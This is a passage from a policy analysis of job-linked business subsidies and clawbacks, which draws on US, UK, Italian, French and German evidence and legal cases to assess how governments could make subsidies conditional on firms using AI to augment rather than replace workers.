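These effects are large for a modest payment. According to PPIC, the average winner received $865,000 and promised 101 jobs, or about $8,600 per job. That is roughly $1,700 per job per year over five years, about a fifth of the $8,000 in the example above.

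One explanation is that hiring decisions are often close. An expanding firm keeps hiring until the next worker is barely worth the cost, so a small subsidy can make several more worth hiring. California's officials also look for firms they think a credit will sway. Decisions to replace workers with AI could be much less close. If software can suddenly do a handler's work for a fraction of the salary, the firm may save tens of thousands of dollars on every handler it replaces. A subsidy that persuades a growing firm to hire may therefore do little to stop a firm from automating.

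The study also does not isolate the effect of the clawback, since every winner's contract included one. The researchers credit both the careful selection of firms and the strict monitoring for their results. They describe those results as a possible upper bound for such programs and are cautious about expecting the same from a much larger one.

Hyman and colleagues estimate that California recaptured 37% of the credits it offered in their sample period through its clawback, although the most common outcome for a firm was no recapture. Some companies gave up their credits voluntarily because they didn't expect to meet their targets.

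### Wider evidence on subsidies tied to jobs

Most US incentives are less selective than California's. Slattery and Zidar calculated in *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* (2020) that states spent between $5 and $216 per resident on business incentives in 2014. The typical state's spending equaled nearly 40% of its corporate tax revenue.

Slattery and Zidar studied 543 businesses that had received subsidies of more than $5 million. To estimate what would have happened without the subsidized firm, they compared each winning county with a runner-up for the same firm. *Tax Subsidy Information and Local Economic Effects* (De Simone, Lester and Raghunandan, 2022) reports that they found an increase of about 1,500 jobs in the recipient's own industry. The effect became statistically weaker as the industry was defined more broadly. That could mean the recipient took workers or business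 from other local employers, in which case counting only the recipient's jobs would exaggerate the benefit.

De Simone and colleagues studied much smaller subsidies, worth $324,000 on average, in 1,165 counties across 27 states between 2008 and 2015. They compared counties that had received subsidies with counties that would receive them later. Employment rose when recipients had to make specific job commitments before getting the money. Disclosure laws and online publication of subsidies did not raise employment on their own.

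This supports writing a specific job target into the contract, since a state can only enforce a target that the firm has agreed to. But selection may also help explain the result. Officials may ask for job targets mainly from firms that already plan to hire, and firms with no such plans are unlikely to agree to them.

The UK's Regional Selective Assistance had terms closer to an augmentation condition. It paid up to 35% of the cost of an investment in a struggling area, mainly in manufacturing. A project had to create jobs or protect ones that would otherwise be lost, and the firm had to show the project would not go ahead without the grant.

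In *Some causal effects of an industrial policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) estimated the effects of a subsidy from changes in which areas were eligible for it. Areas usually become eligible because their economies are doing badly, which can make a subsidy look useless even if it helps. They avoided this problem by using only the part of the changes that came from new European rules. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10%. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies took the money without expanding.

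In an earlier version of the study, *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2012, revised 2016), a 10% larger subsidy raised employment by about 1.5% at plants owned by firms with fewer than 50 workers. At plants owned by larger firms, the estimate was 0.2%, which was not statistically different from zero.

The economists considered two explanations. The first is that small firms may find it harder to borrow, so a grant may pay for projects they could not otherwise afford. If so, young firms should also have responded strongly, because lenders know little about them, but they responded less than older ones. The likelier explanation is therefore that large companies game the grants. A large company has many projects and can ask for a grant toward one it was going to carry out anyway. It can also add jobs at the subsidized plant and cut them at another.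 The economists had no direct evidence that firms did this.

Officials had little chance of stopping it. They could check where a project was and whether the firm had bought the machinery, but if a firm cut jobs, they had no reliable way to test its claim that it would have cut even more without the grant. The government approved around 90% of applications. An office that had to judge whether AI would have replaced more workers without a subsidy would have the same problem, and large firms, which are most likely to use AI, would be the hardest to check.

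California's results seem to contradict the British ones, because Hyman and colleagues left out the smallest firms and still found large effects. Part of the conflict comes from how the studies define a small firm. Hyman and colleagues excluded only firms with revenue below $2 million a year, so their sample could include many that the British study would call small. The programs also chose recipients very differently. California gave credits to about 82 of the 284 applicants in an average round, or 29%, and made recipients commit to numbers it could audit. This probably left large companies less room to collect money for existing plans, though the two studies can't establish that.

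Close selection has its own risks when officials have wide discretion. Cingano, Palomba and colleagues (2025) studied an Italian program that ranked firms partly by objective rules and partly by the preferences of local politicians. Firms that scored well on either measure tended to create more jobs, but the cost per job was higher for those the politicians preferred.

### Who applies when the terms are strict

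Neumark and Grijalva suggest that a clawback might raise employment either by making firms keep their promises or by deterring applications from firms that could not keep them. The second effect could occur even if the state rarely recovered any money, as long as applicants believed that it might.

But a clawback without a fine does little to screen out firms that plan to replace their workers. At worst, such a firm returns the subsidy after having had the use of the money. It therefore has reason to apply if it has any real chance of keeping the subsidy, unless applying and reporting cost too much.

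Suppose applying for the $400,000 credit costs $50,000 in paperwork and advice. Suppose also that a firm planning to replace workers has a 25% chance of having to repay the credit, while an honest firm has a 15% chance because its headcount may fall for other reasons. The table shows each firm's expected gain from applying, with the fine charged on top of repayment.

| Fine | Firm that plans to replace workers | Honest firm |
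|---|---|---|
| None | +$250,000 | +$290,000 |
| 3 times the subsidy | −$50,000 | +$110,000 |
| 5 times the subsidy | −$250,000 | −$10,000 |

With no fine, both firms apply. A fine of three times the subsidy keeps out only the firm that plans to replace workers, while a fine of five times keeps out both. The range of fines that keeps out only the firm planning to replace workers depends on how well the state can tell the two firms apart. If each firm had a 25% chance of having to repay, no fine could discourage one without discouraging the other.

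Even the terms in the middle row may be too harsh for a small business. An honest firm would face a 15% chance of owing $1.6 million, which could bankrupt it, while a large company could accept the same risk as a routine expense. Strict terms could therefore drive away the small firms that responded best in the UK and leave the large ones that took the money without expanding.

Firms that do apply may protect themselves by promising less. In California, a firm that misses a target even slightly can't claim that year's credit until it catches up, so Hyman and colleagues think some firms set cautious targets. Such a firm can then create more jobs than it promised, which makes the program look more successful than it is. The scoring system counters this caution by rewarding bigger promises, and the clawback discourages firms from exaggerating them.

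California also lets a firm skip the scoring stage and go straight to the second review if its chief executive or chief financial officer certifies that, without the credit, the project would go to another state or the firm would dismiss or relocate staff. The firm must then supply details, and officials can reject the firm for misrepresentation. Governments could ask firms seeking an augmentation subsidy for a similar statement that AI would otherwise replace workers. That might help officials find jobs that are really at risk, but it would also favor firms willing to threaten layoffs over, for example, an insurer that had never considered replacing its claims handlers and so could not honestly sign.

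## What happens when governments try to get the money back

A clawback deters a firm only if the firm expects the government to use it. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example dismisses 60 of its 200 claims handlers and the state wants its $400,000 back. The insurer first has to report its headcount. An official checks the report and decides whether the insurer has broken its contract, and a more senior official decides whether to enforce the contract. The two sides then usually negotiate, and the insurer either pays or goes to court. The case can end without repayment at any of these steps.

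### How far cases get

Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues (2012), in *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, reviewed 238 major U.S. state subsidy programs, which together cost more than $11 billion a year. Their organization, Good Jobs First, campaigns for stricter conditions on subsidies. The survey is old but a useful baseline because it covers every state.

| Feature | Programs, out of 238 |
|---|---|
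| Firms must report their results | 215 |
| The state checks those reports independently | 148 |
| The rules include a penalty for missing targets | 178 |
| The penalty is mandatory and has no exceptions | 94 |
| The state publishes the names of firms it has penalized | 14 |

Another 41 programs paid only after firms had met their targets, so they had less need for a penalty. The remaining 19 had little or no recourse against a firm that broke its promise. Where penalties existed, officials in 53 programs could choose whether to apply them, and the rules in 31 excused firms for reasons such as an "act of God", unforeseen business conditions or a good-faith effort that fell short.

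Mattera and colleagues could not determine how often states imposed penalties. Many agencies had no figures or would not share them. Some officials seemed to exaggerate how tough they were, while others played it down for fear of looking hostile to business.

Newer figures are available for Ohio, where the Attorney General lists companies that have broken their agreements. Smathers, in *Outfoxed or Conning Ourselves*, reports that the state took money back on seven of 17 job-creation grants in breach in 2015, and on nine of 16 in 2016. That is 16 of 33, or 48%, close to the 50% chance of recovery in the insurer example. The sums were small, totaling $776,900 for the nine grants in 2016. The state sent only one of the companies to debt collection, and the others agreed to repay or were already repaying in installments.

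Ohio was more lenient with tax credits. It usually ended the credit early and let the company keep what it had already received, and sometimes it did nothing. Its rules also let a company avoid a clawback by reaching half of its job target. If a retention credit had the same threshold, the insurer could dismiss 100 of its 200 handlers and owe nothing.

The type of subsidy also mattered when the computer maker Dell closed a factory in North Carolina, five years after officials had offered it a package worth up to $280 million. According to Mattera and colleagues, Dell returned a $1.5 million state grant and roughly $26 million from local governments, but refused to give up state tax credits worth an estimated $6 million. Massachusetts expected to recover only $3 million from Evergreen Solar, which had received $21 million in direct grants for a factory it then closed.

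### Changing the promise before the deadline

A firm that is about to miss a target can ask the government to lower it. The Texas Enterprise Fund pays cash grants to companies that choose Texas over another state, and it publishes the names of those that have to repay, of which there were 61 by late 2017. That November, two researchers requested the applications and contracts for all 164 grants. They learned that the state had also amended 56 of the contracts, about a third, apparently without telling the public.

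The researchers obtained 48 of the amended contracts. Some changes were technical, such as a new company name, but most made the promise easier to keep:

- Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, had its target cut from 800 jobs to 550. Its grant fell from $5.48 million to $4 million.
- Continental Automotive got two more years to create the same number of jobs.
- Comerica, a bank that had promised 200 jobs in return for $3.5 million, gained the right to count employees of its subsidiaries. It could also count 15 executives, including the chief executive, as new jobs if they moved to Dallas or Houston.

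In one case the state reduced the number of jobs a company owed the day before its deadline.

Texas law lets companies object to the release of records that could help their competitors, and companies objected in 45 of the 164 cases. Those with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percentage points more likely to object than the rest. Companies that had already paid a clawback were 12 to 15 points less likely to object, although this result weakened when the researchers controlled for investment size. The researchers suspect that companies were trying to hide that they had quietly reduced their promises, and that those whose clawbacks were already public had less to hide.

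The details fit the researchers' explanation. Of the 11 companies that had lowered their job targets, nine had also paid a public clawback, and only two objected. Objections were most common among companies that had widened the definition of a job, which were also less likely to have paid anything back. However, the sample is small, and some companies may have had lawyers who routinely objected.

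An augmentation condition would leave more room for this kind of amendment because "augmentation" is harder to define than "job." A week before a report was due, the insurer and the state could agree to count anyone who supervises the software as an augmented claims handler, and the state would then record that the insurer had kept its promise.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In 2017 Wisconsin made its largest deal, offering Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a flat-screen factory that was supposed to employ as many as 13,000 people. The state later changed the deal publicly. Foxconn could earn the credits only by hiring and investing first, so the early disputes were about whether to pay at all.

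In 2018 Foxconn hired 178 people, short of its target of 260, and missed a tax credit of up to $9.5 million (WPR, *WEDC Says Foxconn Not Eligible For State Tax Credits Under Current Contract*). For 2019 it needed at least 520 employees and reported more than 550, which BizTimes Milwaukee (2020) calculated could have earned it $45 million. Wisconsin counted only 281 eligible employees (WPR, *Foxconn Objects To Wisconsin's Denial Of Tax Credits*, 2020). Foxconn still insisted that it had more than 520 full-time workers and had invested $750 million (WUWM, 2020).

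So even a headcount can be disputed when the parties disagree about which workers to include. In 2020 the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau found that the state's own written procedures allowed credits for the wages of people who did no work in Wisconsin, contrary to the law and the contract.

The state's second reason for refusing payment was that Foxconn was no longer building the factory described in the contract. The state offered to negotiate new terms, according to CBS News' *Wisconsin says Foxconn's scaled-back factory won't get tax credits*, and the two sides agreed on them in April 2021. The new terms let Foxconn earn up to $80 million over six years for creating 1,454 jobs and investing $672 million, whatever it chose to make. The governor's press release, Urban Milwaukee's *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*, counts the whole reduction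 as a saving. Much of that money was never likely to be paid, because Foxconn had shown little sign of earning it.

The new contract was still a better deal for the state. The maximum credit per promised job, including credits for investment, fell from about $219,000 to $55,000. The clawback was also stronger. Smathers calculates that under the original terms, Wisconsin could have recovered about 95% of its credits if Foxconn had performed fully for five years and then left, but only 14% if it had left at the end of the fifteenth year. The new terms allow the state to recover all of the incentives it pays each year if Foxconn defaults. Neither contract could undo the hundreds of millions of dollars that state and local governments had spent on roads and other infrastructure for the project.

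Foxconn then met its smaller promises. It needed 747 eligible jobs at the end of 2021 and had 768. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau found that officials had followed the rules when checking those jobs. By the end of 2024, Foxconn had 1,242 jobs and had qualified for $62.9 million in credits, according to the state's development agency, WEDC (2025). In November 2025, the agency amended the contract again, raising the maximum credit to $96 million and the target to 2,616 jobs by the end of 2029. The amendment came five weeks before the deadline for the earlier target of 1,454 jobs. Foxconn had been 212 jobs short of that target at the end of 2024.

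### General Motors in Ohio

Between 2009 and 2016, General Motors received $60.3 million in Ohio tax credits for its car factory in Lordstown. It agreed to add 200 jobs, retain 3,700 employees and keep the factory open until at least 2027. GM created more than 800 jobs, according to ECJ News, but it broke the agreement by ending production in March 2019.

A year later the state's development agency told GM it would recommend full repayment, as ProPublica's *GM Closed the Lordstown Auto Plant* revealed. GM asked the state to waive all or most of the debt, citing the collapse in demand for small cars, the pandemic and its other operations in Ohio. These arguments had a basis in the agreements, which let officials consider market conditions and other operations in the state.

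Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, wanted GM to repay all $60 million in tax incentives. He argued that repayment would cost GM 1% of what it had saved in 2019 by closing the factory, according to Bricker Graydon's *Ohio Attorney General pushes for GM to repay $60M in tax incentives*. That would put the savings at about $6 billion, which seems high for one factory.

In September 2020 Ohio settled with GM for $28 million, or 46% of the credits, plus $12 million for education, training and infrastructure in the area. On the same day the state awarded GM a new tax credit, worth an estimated $13.8 million over 15 years, for a battery factory next door that was to create 1,000 jobs. ProPublica's *Ohio Just Ordered GM to Repay $28 Million in Tax Breaks* quotes Greg LeRoy, head of Good Jobs First, who called the $28 million the biggest clawback his group could point to in the country. The new credit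 is for new jobs, so it isn't simply a refund to GM, but the company expected those jobs to pay $10 to $17 an hour, less than car assembly.

GM had until the end of 2022 to pay, almost four years after the Lordstown plant built its last car. The Business Journal's *Tax Authority Says GM Owes $28M for Violating Lordstown Agreement* describes the settlement as a forbearance agreement, which allowed the state to take further action if GM did not comply.

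### Full repayment after partial performance

Two cities with much smaller claims sued and won their full claims. In 1999 the city of Charlotte, Michigan, gave the glass manufacturer Owens-Brockway a 12-year tax reduction for modernizing its factory and keeping at least 130 jobs. The company complied for more than ten years, then stopped production in 2010 and began to remove the equipment. The contract required Owens-Brockway to refund all the tax reductions if it closed the factory early.

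Owens-Brockway argued that it had not "closed" the factory as the contract defined the term, because 70% to 85% of the equipment by original cost was still there. A furnace at the end of its life accounted for more than half of the original cost, and nobody could have moved it without destroying it. The company had also valued the remaining equipment at only $250,000 in a court filing. The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected the company's argument in *Owens-Brockway Glass Container Inc v. State Tax Commission* (2014) and upheld an award of $4,015,875.

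In the other case, *Westlake v. VWS, Inc* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2014), a sewing machine company left the city of Westlake about ten years into a 15-year tax exemption. The contract didn't say how long the company had to stay, so the trial court ruled in the company's favor. The appeals court reversed that decision by two to one. It held that the 15-year term was fundamental to the deal and ordered the company to repay $359,913. The dissenting judge thought the contract was ambiguous and wanted a trial to settle what it meant.

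| Case | Subsidy received | How long the firm performed | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Lordstown | $60.3 million | About ten years, with the factory due to stay open until at least 2027 | $28 million agreed, plus $12 million for the area |
| Owens-Brockway | $4.0 million | Ten years and four months of 12 years | All of it |
| VWS | About $360,000 | About ten of 15 years | All of it |

Kutak Rock's *Owens-Brockway, VWS and the Problem of 100% Clawbacks* argues on behalf of business that full repayment is unfair when a firm has done most of what it promised. The refund grows with each year of tax reductions, even though leaving later does less harm. Owens-Brockway would have owed the largest refund if it had closed the factory one day before its contract ended, when the damage would have been smallest. A refund proportional to the time it actually missed would have been about $560,000.

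The Michigan judges replied that a firm that stays longer also earns more. The company had planned to close the factory in the late 1990s, but with the tax reduction and new equipment it made more than $57 million in profit there. The judges also thought a full refund was not excessive, because the damage to a city from losing an employer is so hard to calculate.

A proportional refund seems fairer to a firm that is forced to close. But for an augmentation condition, it has a drawback that didn't arise with the glass factory. If AI keeps improving, replacing workers becomes more profitable each year, while the refund a firm would owe for doing so shrinks.

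### Intel, Italy and France

National governments also bargain over conditions. In August 2025 the US government converted chip grants to Intel into shares. Intel had been due to receive about $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories, as it met construction and production milestones. It had already received $2.2 billion of that. According to Intel's announcement, the government used the unpaid $5.7 billion and another $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips to buy 9.9% of the company. The government also gave up the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion.

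Taxpayers may gain if the shares rise, but as a shareholder the government can't ask for its money back because a factory is late or employs too few people. Holding shares would conflict more sharply with a condition that firms use AI to augment workers, because a government with shares in an insurer would profit when software replaced the claims handlers.

Italy's 2018 "Dignity Decree" sets a general rule for firms whose state aid takes account of the effect on employment. A firm that cuts more than 10% of the jobs at the aided site within five years of completing its investment loses the same proportion of the aid, and one that cuts more than 50% loses all of it. Under this rule, the insurer would lose 30% of its $400,000, or $120,000, if it dismissed 60 of its 200 handlers.

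But the Italian rule exempts job cuts made for a "justified objective reason", which in Italian labor law covers reasons connected with production and the organization of work. An employer that reorganized a department around AI could plausibly claim the exemption. Applying the rule could therefore lead to a dispute over the employer's motives, even though its first test is simple arithmetic.

In July 2025, a French Senate inquiry reported on public aid for large companies. The senators had to make their own estimate of what the state spends on business aid, which came to €211 billion for 2023, spread over more than 2,200 schemes. They recommended that companies repay aid in full if they move the subsidized activity abroad within two years. Officials could usually see that a factory had moved, but would find it much harder to see that software had taken over a department's work while the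 office stayed open.

### Why officials renegotiate

A large employer can threaten further harm if a government demands repayment. GM reminded Ohio that it had six other facilities in the state and was about to build a $2.3 billion battery factory. An official who insisted that GM repay $60 million would at least have had to consider that the factory might be at risk.

A failed deal also embarrasses politicians, especially those who announced it at a ribbon-cutting. Amending the deal spares them and the firm that embarrassment, which may be why Texas agreed to so many amendments.

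Lawsuits are slow, and the government that sues may not keep all the proceeds. Charlotte's case took about four years from the first filing to the Michigan Supreme Court's refusal to hear the company's appeal. By then the judgment was $4.4 million. The city received $882,938, a fifth, because the rest belonged to the schools, the county and other bodies that had also lost tax revenue, according to County Journal's *Council examines best use of $882,938 received from Owens-Brockway suit*. A city that had to pay for the whole case but expected only a fifth of the money would have less reason to sue.

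Officials also worry that a reputation for clawbacks will drive employers to other states. LeRoy says there is no evidence of this, and points out that states such as Texas and Illinois took back more money during the downturn after 2008 without reporting any harm. But he is an advocate, and states would not necessarily know about companies that ruled them out without contacting them. The fear can also influence officials' decisions even if it is unjustified.

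Renegotiation can still be the right choice after a real shock. If a pandemic halved the insurer's business, a demand for $400,000 could endanger the 140 remaining jobs. Wisconsin would have gained little by insisting on a factory that Foxconn was no longer going to build. A state could also postpone a repayment instead of canceling it, which would help a firm through a bad year without rewarding it for breaking its promise.

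It is hard to define in advance what counts as a shock. Smathers notes that Ohio's contracts commonly define poor "market conditions" as consecutive months of decline in manufacturing, as measured by the Federal Reserve, a figure no single company can manipulate. Without such a clause, a firm may get no relief. In *State of Ohio Dept. of Dev. v. Matrix Centennial, L.L.C* (Midpage), a developer blamed the recession for failing to finish an office building on time, but the court let Ohio recover the full $755,920 it had paid.

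A loosely worded clause would be dangerous in an augmentation condition, because the insurer could use AI itself as the excuse. It could say that its rivals had automated, premiums had fallen and market conditions had forced it to follow. This might well be true, but the subsidy was supposed to help the insurer resist that pressure.

### When the firm denies that AI was the cause

The two cities won in court on facts that outsiders could see. Charlotte had to prove that the glass factory had closed, and it used the company's own valuation and an expert who had seen the stripped building. In the Westlake case nobody disputed the facts, so the judges could decide without a trial. They also said that the company would not have owed a full refund if it had only missed its payroll threshold in some year despite a good-faith effort. An insurer that replaces 60 of its 200 handlers looks more like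 a firm with a payroll shortfall than one that has left the city.

A dispute over AI would be harder at every stage:

| Stage | Missed headcount target | Disputed replacement by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's filing | A number | A number and a reason |
| Check | Compare with wage records | Read planning documents, study the software and interview managers |
| Finding of breach | Subtract one number from another | Estimate how many people the firm would have employed without AI |
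| Court | Often no trial, if the parties accept the numbers | Probably a trial, with experts on both sides |

The difference would also affect cases that never reach a judge, because both sides settle according to what they expect a judge to do. Suppose the insurer has missed a plain headcount target. The state has a 90% chance of winning back its $400,000, and a lawsuit would cost each side $40,000. On average, the state would gain $320,000 by suing, and the insurer would lose $400,000 by fighting. Both would prefer a settlement between those figures. If they settle at the midpoint, the insurer pays $360,000.

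Now suppose the state has to prove that AI replaced the handlers. Its chance of winning is 40%, and experts and document searches raise each side's costs to $150,000. On average, the state would gain only $10,000 by suing, while the insurer would lose $310,000 by fighting. A settlement halfway between those figures would be $160,000, but the insurer's lawyers would know how little the state stood to gain from a trial and could hold out for much less. An official could sensibly accept $50,000, even if the insurer had broken its promise and would keep $350,000 of the credit. An insurer that had replaced nobody might also pay the $50,000, because defending itself in court would cost $150,000.

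## Conditions and funding channels that need less proof

The state's case in that dispute was weak because it had to prove why 60 handlers lost their jobs. A government can avoid this question by paying for something easier to observe, such as wages, or by relying on workers' own judgment of an AI system. It can also spend in ways that don't require judging a firm's conduct. Three questions help compare these options: whether officials can check compliance, whether firms that comply are augmenting workers, and how a firm could comply without changing what it does.

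### Paying for training and redeployment

Training is the most common proxy condition in current proposals. But the credit that Gottheimer and Lawler propose could pay for relabelled courses, or for training workers who then lose their jobs. Two other proposals make the money depend on a result.

In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan suggests a training credit that a firm could use in thirds, one for each year that the trained worker remains employed, whether at that firm or another. A $2,400 credit for training one claims handler would be worth $800 a year for up to three years. Officials could confirm from payroll records that the handler had a job, and a firm could shrink without losing the credit if the people it trained found other work.

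However, this design rewards firms more for training the people who need it least. Suppose the insurer thinks its most experienced handlers each have a 95% chance of being in work in each of the three years, while those it plans to let go each have a 70% chance. The credit is then worth an average of $2,280 for each experienced handler and $1,680 for each of the others. A higher rate for workers at risk of losing their jobs could reverse this, but it would again tempt the insurer to exaggerate the risk.

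Representative Sam Liccardo's SKILL Act would give employers that support a qualifying college program $2,500 for each student who completes it and another $2,500 for each graduate they hire, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). The budget of $500 million a year would cover 100,000 students who both finish and get hired. A college's graduation record is harder to relabel than a training session run by the firm's own staff. But the proposal as reported includes no check on who left the firm, so the insurer could dismiss 20 handlers, hire 20 graduates of a program it supports and collect $100,000.

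A government could also pay for redeployment, for example by giving the insurer a fixed sum for each handler who moves to a different job at the company and earns at least as much a year later. The eight fraud investigators would qualify. Payroll records would confirm their pay but not that their work had changed, since the insurer could give them new titles without changing what they do. The payment would also reward the insurer for moving handlers out of their old jobs, but not for keeping them in those jobs with better software.

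### Wage and apprenticeship terms in energy credits

The United States has tried proxy conditions on a large scale in the clean energy tax breaks of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Twelve of the law's 21 energy tax provisions are more generous to companies that meet certain labor terms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) Wage and Apprenticeship Requirements* (2026) explains. Under the main investment credits, a company can typically deduct 6% of a project's cost from its taxes, or 30% if it meets the terms. On a $10 million project, that is the difference between $600,000 and $3 million. There are two main terms:

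- **Wages.** Everyone who does manual work on the construction must earn at least the prevailing wage, which is the average for similar work in the area. The Labor Department publishes the rates.
- **Apprentices.** Registered apprentices must do at least 15% of the labor hours, or 12.5% if construction began in 2023. Any company with four or more people on the project must employ at least one apprentice.

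An inspector can compare a worker's pay with a published rate without choosing a baseline or determining the company's motives. The wage rule also covers contractors, who would leave a gap in an augmentation condition. A company claiming the credit must ensure that its contractors and subcontractors pay the prevailing wage too, even to people who count as self-employed for other tax purposes. The IRS's *Frequently asked questions about the prevailing wage and apprenticeship* says that payroll records for all these workers must be available on request.

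A company that breaks the terms can keep the larger credit if it makes certain payments. If it underpaid workers, it pays them the shortfall with interest and pays the IRS a penalty of $5,000 per worker. If apprentices worked too few hours, it pays the IRS $50 for each missing hour, or $500 if the IRS finds "intentional disregard" of the rules.

Suppose the $10 million project takes 40,000 hours of labor, so apprentices should do 6,000 of them, and the company uses none. At $50 an hour, it owes a $300,000 penalty, an eighth of the $2.4 million it gains from the larger credit. At $500 an hour, it owes $3 million, which is more than it gains. The deterrent therefore depends on whether the IRS can establish intent, even though meeting the terms doesn't depend on intent. The IRS has at least listed signs of intent that can be checked in records, such as whether the company reviewed its payroll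 every quarter and told workers how to report underpayment.

Companies also have lawful ways around the apprenticeship rule. If a company asks a registered program for apprentices and gets no answer within five business days, it is treated as having complied with the rule for that request for up to a year. The Congressional Research Service thinks this exception may limit the rule's effect. A company that didn't want apprentices could send its request to a program it expected to be full.

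Job titles are a weakness here too. Two tax advisers note in Bloomberg Law's *Complex Wage Rules Make Energy Tax Credits Ripe for IRS Audits* (2025) that the Labor Department distinguishes between people who insulate mechanical systems and people who insulate walls. Wage rates for similar classes can differ by as much as 50%, so a company can save a lot by using the lower-paid class, by mistake or on purpose.

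There is little evidence on how well companies comply. By January 2025, the IRS had internal data on the use of only six of the 21 tax provisions, according to GAO's *Energy-Related Tax Expenditures* (2025). GAO adds that the IRS generally collects only the data it needs to administer the tax code, which may not be enough to evaluate the credits. The two tax advisers wrote in April 2025 that the IRS had still not settled how it would audit the labor terms. *Energy tax credit audits* (July 2026), by the accounting firm RSM, still listed the labor terms only as a possible audit focus.

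Payroll terms are easy to check, but the IRS also has fewer people to check them. Its examination and collection staff fell 36%, from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The 2022 law had given the agency extra enforcement money that it could spend until September 2031. Congress has since taken back much of the law's IRS funding, and TIGTA's *Snapshot* (2026) shows that only $85 million of the enforcement money remained in March 2026.

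A 2025 tax law ended some credits early, but the labor terms still apply to the rest. To qualify, wind and solar projects must have started construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027, according to National Law Review. The credit for vehicle charging equipment and the deduction for efficient commercial buildings have closed to new projects. Energy storage, hydropower, geothermal and nuclear projects can still qualify, according to Foley & Lardner's *ITC and PTC Changes Under the Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The same law gave fuel cells the full 30% credit without any labor terms, so an industry that dislikes such terms can hope to have them removed.

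An AI credit could copy this structure, even though paying electricians properly has nothing to do with augmentation. The state could give the insurer 4% of the price of its $2 million software, or $80,000, without conditions. It could raise the credit to 20%, or $400,000, if everyone employed on the day of purchase kept their hours and pay. If the insurer cut somebody's pay, it could make up the shortfall and pay a penalty instead of losing the whole credit, which a production would have lost under the New York film bills. The state could also copy the apprenticeship rule and require trainees to handle, say, 10% of claims hours. This would protect some entry-level jobs, but the insurer could still have trainees do nothing except click "approve".

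### Paying afterwards for the jobs that remain

A promise to keep workers is easier to enforce if the state pays in arrears. The insurer's $400,000, spread over 200 handlers and 12 quarters, comes to about $167 per handler per quarter. Suppose the state pays this at the end of each quarter for every original handler still on the payroll at full pay. If the insurer dismisses 60 handlers after a year, it collects $320,000 in total, and the state keeps the other $80,000 without having to sue.

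Here the insurer would know the terms in advance, whereas much of the Employee Retention Credit rewarded employers for decisions they had made before they knew they would qualify. But by the deterrence formula given earlier, a reward of $667 a year is too small to outweigh a saving of $60,000, even if the state loses no money to firms that break their promises. Late payment is also less useful to small firms that find it hard to borrow.

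Short-time work schemes, such as California's Work Share, replace part of the pay that employees lose when a firm cuts hours instead of jobs. These schemes spend more on each job at risk. In May 2020, they supported 33% of employees in France and 21% across the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The heterogeneous impact of short-time work*, studied the French scheme during the 2008–2009 recession. Local offices decided which firms could join, and some approved a larger share of applications than others, so the economists could compare firms that faced similar falls in demand but had different chances of being accepted. They sorted firms into five groups by how badly the recession was likely to hit them. In the worst-hit group, the scheme saved 0.6 jobs for each additional worker enrolled. In the other four groups, it had no detectable effect on employment,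 and people worked fewer hours.

Among the worst-hit firms, each job saved cost €2,700, or 7% of a year's labor costs. Across all firms, the figure was 45% of a year's labor costs. The difference is mostly windfall, because firms with a mild drop in business put people on short hours even though their jobs were never in danger. Cahuc and colleagues still consider the scheme cheaper than a general wage subsidy, which pays for every hour worked, including hours the firm would have paid for anyway.

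To reduce windfalls, they suggest limiting the scheme to firms with large falls in revenue. This would work badly for AI, because a firm that replaces workers with software may have rising revenue. Block, for example, cut 40% of its staff while its gross profit was growing. A revenue test would exclude such a firm, but without one the government would pay many firms to keep jobs that were already safe.

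The scheme also assumes that the work will come back. A factory that keeps its welders through a recession needs them when orders recover. If software has permanently taken over half of a handler's work, the subsidy either continues indefinitely or only delays the layoff. Cahuc and colleagues advise caution outside recessions, partly because such schemes keep people from moving to more productive firms. Sperling's aim of slowing sudden job losses would justify a limited period of support, perhaps with retraining during the free hours. But this would delay job losses rather than bring about augmentation, and officials would have to check that people were not working the hours the state was compensating them for.

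### Letting workers certify the plan

The insurer's handlers know whether the software helps them or does their job while they watch. A government could therefore pay the subsidy only if the handlers' representatives approve the insurer's plan. Before buying the software, the insurer would tell the representatives in writing how many handlers it expected to employ, what training it would offer and which tasks the software would do. The representatives would question managers, perhaps with help from an independent expert, and negotiate changes. A year later, they would either confirm that the insurer had followed the agreed plan or object. The subsidy office would check two signatures and investigate only if there was an objection.

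US tax law already waives some penalties for companies with union agreements. Under the energy credits, a company that builds under a qualifying project labor agreement (a union contract for one construction project) does not owe the penalties for using too few apprentices. It can also avoid the $5,000 penalties for underpaying workers if it corrects the pay in time. The New York film bills would have gone further by exempting productions whose union had agreed to workers being replaced.

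Germany has the institutions such a rule would need. Employees can elect a works council to negotiate with management over matters such as scheduling and performance monitoring. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* reports that a 2021 law confirmed that councils' right to be consulted about new technology covers AI, and made employers pay for an expert to advise councils on it. On some subjects, including guidelines for selecting people to hire, transfer or dismiss, the council has co-determination rights, so the employer generally needs its agreement. The right to be consulted is weaker because an employer can hear the council's objections and still buy the software. A subsidy that required the council's signature would give the council something closer to a veto, at least at firms that wanted the money.

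Agreements at the telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom go further. Management must consult the works council before buying new technology, and the two sides assess the risks and decide together whether to reject the tool or negotiate over it. Management also presents a plan of coming digital projects and discusses how they will affect jobs and the content of work. Call center staff could choose whether to use an AI assistant that looks up information for them. Most used it and helped correct its mistakes.

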